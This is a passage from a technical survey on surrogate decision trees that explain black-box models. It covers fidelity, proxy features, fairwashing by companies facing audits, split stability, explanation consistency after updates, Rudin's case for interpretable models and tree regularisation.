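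The search can also protect small groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that there are alternatives between fidelity on a finite sample and agreement on every possible input. One would be to require a minimum fidelity in each named group. If the minimum were 80% in the loan example, the search would fail, because no tree with one split reaches that level for both employees and the self-employed. The user would then learn that the size limit is too small.

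If a model is right 95% of the time, a tree can match all of its correct outputs and none of its mistakes, and still have 95% fidelity. When the true answers are available, it is therefore also worth measuring fidelity separately on the inputs the model gets wrong. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts rule lists from neural networks, does this because people often use explanations for debugging.

### A stand-in for the feature the model uses

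A tree can match most of a model's outputs by splitting on a feature the model does not use. Suppose a model refuses everyone in group B and approves everyone in group A. Each group has 500 applicants. In group A, 480 live north of a river, and in group B, 480 live south of it. A tree that splits on the side of the river where an applicant lives matches the model on 960 of the 1,000 applicants. A reader of the tree would conclude that the model uses addresses, and might advise someone in group B to move north, which would not change the model's decision.

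If all of group A lived in the north and all of group B in the south, the district tree would have perfect fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way. They also show when it can happen with imperfect stand-ins. Let L be the share of inputs on which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the disagreement between the model and the best substitute model that avoids the prohibited features. Finally, let $\epsilon_A$ be the fidelity lost by also keeping those features out of the explanation of the substitute. Some explanation without the prohibited features then disagrees with the original model on at most

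$$L + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

of the inputs. The middle term has a factor of 2 because the argument goes from the model to the substitute and back. If L is 2% and the other two quantities are 1% each, the total is 5%, so a reader who insists on 95% fidelity would accept the misleading explanation.

Queries that break the correlation between district and group can show that district is only a stand-in. The model's output stays the same when only an applicant's district changes, but flips when only the group changes. If all four combinations of group and district are equally common in the sample, the district tree's fidelity drops to 50%, while a tree that splits on group stays at 100%. Such queries are deliberately unrealistic, so they are better suited to this test than to estimating fidelity in normal use.

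The test requires the model to receive the group as an input. If the model receives only the district, the district tree correctly describes how the model works, and measuring the effect on group B is a separate task.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether using stand-in features in an explanation affects people's trust in a classifier. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and made its rules readable so that they could also measure trust among people who saw those rules. Then they generated an explanation that left out race and gender and included features that people consider relevant, such as previous jail time and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation than if they saw the classifier's own rules.

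The explanations in this study were sets of if-then rules, not trees, and the classifier was built to be untrustworthy. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation that looks faithful can deceive experts, but not how often this happens with real models. The method would easily carry over to trees. The program banned the prohibited features and added points for each desired one, much as the explainability score of Joshi and colleagues rewards favoured features. A user who gives high weights to respectable features may therefore produce a misleading tree by accident.

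### Fair-looking trees for unfair models

A company can also use a surrogate to mislead on purpose. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. In their example, a company that fears an audit shows the auditor a surrogate that is fairer than the model it imitates.

Their program, LaundryML, produces rule lists, which are equivalent to trees with a leaf on one side of every split. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

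$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda K.$$

Here K is the number of rules, and unfairness is the absolute difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The company sets β according to how much it cares about looking fair. Suppose one list disagrees with the model on 4% of inputs and has an unfairness of 0.30, while another of the same length disagrees on 8% and has an unfairness of 0.10. With β = 0, the first list has the lower score and is chosen. With β = 0.5, the scores before the length penalty are 0.17 and 0.09, so the second is chosen.

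After finding the best list, LaundryML removes one of that list's conditions from the permitted set and searches again, then repeats this for the other conditions. The company can then pick the most convenient of the resulting plausible explanations. A variant does the same for the explanation of a single decision.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested the program on models trained on census records, where the bias concerned gender, and on criminal records from Florida, where it concerned race. In both cases they found rule lists that had high fidelity but were considerably less unfair than the model.

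The identity for approval gaps implies that a tree with fidelity F can change the gap between two groups by at most (1 − F)/p, where p is the smaller group's share of the inputs. At 95% fidelity, this limit is 10 points for groups of equal size but 50 points if the smaller group is a tenth of the inputs. For example, a model might approve 60% of the majority and 30% of a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants. A tree that matches the model except for approving another 30% of the minority removes the gap and still has 97% fidelity.

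An auditor who can query the model can compute approval rates for each group directly from its outputs, without relying on the company's tree. An auditor who also wants a tree should choose the features and inputs and run the search themselves.

### Different trees from fresh samples

Greedy growth picks the split with the highest estimated gain, and the estimates vary from sample to sample. If two splits are nearly tied, chance decides between them. Suppose that their true gains are 0.100 and 0.098, and that the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of $0.3/\sqrt{n}$ for n sampled inputs:

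| Sampled inputs | Chance of picking the worse split | Chance that two samples give different splits |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 42% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 3% |

Halving the difference between two splits' true gains quadruples the sample needed to pick the better one with the same reliability. A change in the top split also sends different inputs down each branch, so the lower splits are likely to change too. Near-ties often arise because one feature stands in for another. If group and district divide applicants in almost the same way, one sample may give a tree about group and the next a tree about district. Exact search can have the same problem because whole trees can also be nearly tied.

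*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) uses the black box to settle near-ties between candidate splits. At each node, the program generates inputs by adding random noise to the training examples that reach the node, labels them with the black box's outputs, and compares the best split with every rival. It then estimates the probability that each rival would beat that split on a fresh sample. If these probabilities add up to more than a chosen limit, the program generates more inputs and repeats the comparison, up to a maximum number of inputs.

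In a test on a random forest trained on simulated data with five features, 100 trees were grown to explain the forest at each of three limits on the number of inputs per node. With a limit of one million, all 100 trees had the same structure, but the structures varied at the lower limits. The trees' agreement with the forest averaged 95% and hardly changed with the limit. High fidelity therefore doesn't indicate that an explanation is stable.

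In a second test, the forest was trained on data from 836 people to diagnose severe depression from an 88-question survey. With up to 500,000 inputs per split, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree. It uses at most five questions per diagnosis and matches the forest 90% of the time. Even so, for some splits, 500,000 inputs were not enough to identify a clearly best choice.

Zhou and colleagues point out that stability matters more when a tree explains another model than when it replaces that model. A tree that makes the decisions itself explains them even if its structure is partly due to chance, but a tree meant to show how another model works should show the same thing on a second run. Their method holds the forest fixed, so it doesn't test whether a forest trained on other patients would lead to the same tree.

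Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, choose each split by repeated sampling. Their program draws a new sample and finds the best split about 100 times, then uses the feature selected most often and that feature's most common threshold. They prove that the chosen split converges to the best one as samples grow, provided that there is a single best split and that the program samples uniformly and searches greedily. In a simulation with nine splits, the same feature was selected every time at eight of them and 97% of the time at the ninth.

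A vote can't resolve a near tie between two features. If one feature wins 52% of samples on average and the other wins 48%, the second will lead after 100 samples about three times in ten. The count is still useful, because a reader who sees "52 of 100" knows not to attach much importance to the choice.

To save time, Lu and Lee stabilise only the top splits, which people will read, and grow large ordinary subtrees below them. The top splits can mislead when read alone, because the subtrees may account for most of the tree's improvement in fit. For a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston, the top splits account for 74.5% of that improvement, but for a support vector machine (another kind of black box) trained on the same data, they account for only 26.3%. Two branches in the second tree contain none of the observed houses, which can happen when points are sampled uniformly.

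Both trees rely on the social status of the neighbourhood and the number of rooms, but the forest's tree also uses air pollution, while the other uses crime. Lu and Lee consider both interpretations valid, and suggest that an estate agent could choose the one that matches a client's concerns. That may be reasonable for learning about houses, since both models describe the same market, but it would be a mistake when the aim is to understand a particular model, because each tree explains a different one.

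### Keeping explanations consistent after an update

Trees also change when people refit them to newer data. Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, proposes a penalty for unnecessary changes to a prediction's explanation, defined as the set of conditions on the path to the leaf. The simplest version of the penalty counts the features that appear on only one of the old and new paths and divides by the total number of features. If the old path tests income and age, the new one tests income and dependants, and there are four features, the change is 2/4 = 0.5. Other versions measure how far the thresholds have moved.

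Suzuki's program grows a tree as CART does, but it weighs each split's gain in accuracy against how much the split changes the explanations given by an old tree. It penalizes changes only for examples that the old tree classified correctly. On ten data sets, Suzuki fitted an old tree to 500 examples and a new one to 1,000, including the original 500. With a light penalty, the new trees were about as accurate as CART's and their explanations changed less. A heavier penalty kept the explanations closer to the old ones but reduced the gain in accuracy. Suzuki didn't test whether people benefit from more consistent explanations.

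These trees were fitted to true labels. To fit a surrogate, one would use the black box's outputs instead and apply the penalty only where the old tree matches the current model. Otherwise, the penalty could preserve the old explanation after the model's behaviour had changed.

### Using a readable model from the start

Cynthia Rudin, who co-developed the tree-search program SPLIT, has argued that high-stakes decisions should use a model that is interpretable from the start. If the decision-maker uses the tree itself, there is no black box for the tree to misrepresent.

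The relation between fidelity and accuracy supports her position. A tree with 99% fidelity is at most one percentage point less accurate than the model, so whoever runs the model could usually switch to the tree with little loss. If the best readable tree has only 80% fidelity, switching might reduce accuracy much more, but the tree is then also a poor explanation. The surrogates that deserve the most trust are the ones that could most easily replace their models. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, however, so a small loss in accuracy could still include especially harmful mistakes.

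A readable model can also be much less accurate than a black box. In Lu and Lee's test on house prices, the average squared error was 10.9 for the random forest and 24.9 for an ordinary tree. The tree they fitted to the forest's outputs had an error of 14.9, but it needed subtrees too large to be readable.

Other replies concern people who can't choose the model. As Aïvodji and colleagues note, building a transparent model requires the cooperation of whoever trains and uses it. A defendant can't replace COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether someone will reoffend, with a readable alternative. An auditor has to find out what the deployed model does, and building a better model would not reveal that.

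If a model will stay in use for years, a surrogate can also serve as a record of what people have learned about it. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based surrogate that must match a fixed model on every observation made so far. When a new observation contradicts the rules, a program revises them, and the documentation records the change so that outsiders can check it. The surrogate then has no known disagreements with the model, but it can still be wrong about inputs that nobody has tried. Matching every observation may also push the rules past any fixed limit on size.

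None of these replies helps a bank or hospital still choosing a model. For them, Rudin's argument stands unless the black box is better by enough to justify the difficulty of checking it.

### Training the model so that a small tree can imitate it

Someone who controls the training can also make the black box itself easier to imitate. Tree regularisation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network to minimise

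$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{average path length}.$$

To compute the second term, the program labels the training inputs with the network's current outputs, fits a tree to them, and measures the average number of splits an input passes through (the average path length). A larger λ gives a network that a simpler tree can imitate, but the network is usually less accurate. The tree-fitting step isn't differentiable, so a second, small network learns to predict the average path length from the first network's parameters and supplies the gradient.

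Requiring one simple tree to cover all inputs can be too strict. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides the inputs into regions that people already recognise, such as surgical and other patients, and fits a separate tree to each. Penalising the sum of the path lengths made the network trivial in easy regions and left it complicated in hard ones. Penalising only the region with the longest paths avoided this but made training take about nine times as long. The final version penalises the few most complicated regions together, which gives similar results at normal speed.

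They first tried this on an artificial task with five regions and noisy labels:

| Training method | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---:|---:|
| No penalty | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| One tree per region | 93.1% | 8.2 |

On six real data sets, the fidelity of the regional trees ranged from 87.6% to 91.0% and averaged 89%. Wu and colleagues consider perfect fidelity undesirable because they want the network to disagree with the tree on difficult cases. But a tree with 89% fidelity overall could disagree with the network on every member of a group that makes up 11% of the inputs, so users still have to find out where the two disagree. A short average path doesn't guarantee a small tree, since a complete tree with eight splits on every path has 255 splits. Someone with a limit on nodes would have to fit a tree within that limit after training the network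 and measure its fidelity again.

Specialist clinicians found the regional trees useful. One confirmed that a patient's mental status was key to predicting the need for a ventilator. Another preferred a regional tree for HIV patients to a tree trained directly on the same region's data, because the regional tree's splits captured more genetic information about the virus. These were individual experts' comments, not a controlled comparison.

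Other penalties act on the network's weights. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) report in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* that their L1-orthogonal penalty preserves the network's accuracy and lets small trees imitate the network more closely than other penalties do.

In *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025) train the network and its surrogate together. Each step first adjusts the surrogate to match the network more closely. It then changes the network in a direction that reduces both its prediction error and its disagreement with the surrogate, if such a direction exists. The surrogate must be trainable by gradient descent. Charalampakos and colleagues mention a tree with smooth splits as one option, but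 all their experiments use linear surrogates.

They call the average squared difference between the two models' outputs "fidelity", so lower values are better. The table calls it disagreement. Prediction scores for the first two data sets are F1 scores, where higher is better, and those for housing are squared errors, where lower is better:

| Data | Network trained alone | Network trained jointly | Linear model | Disagreement, alone | Disagreement, joint |
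|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult income | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.000012 |
| MAGIC | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |
| California housing | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.014 |

According to the abstract, accuracy drops by less than 3 percentage points, but the F1 score on MAGIC fell by 4. On the income data, the outputs of the jointly trained network and its linear surrogate typically differ by only about 0.0035. The surrogate could presumably replace the network, which supports Rudin's position.

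Charalampakos and colleagues also trained the network and the surrogate at the same time without letting the disagreement between them influence the network. On the income data, the disagreement was 0.09, no better than when they fitted the surrogate afterwards. The improvement therefore came from changing the network, so joint training can't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.
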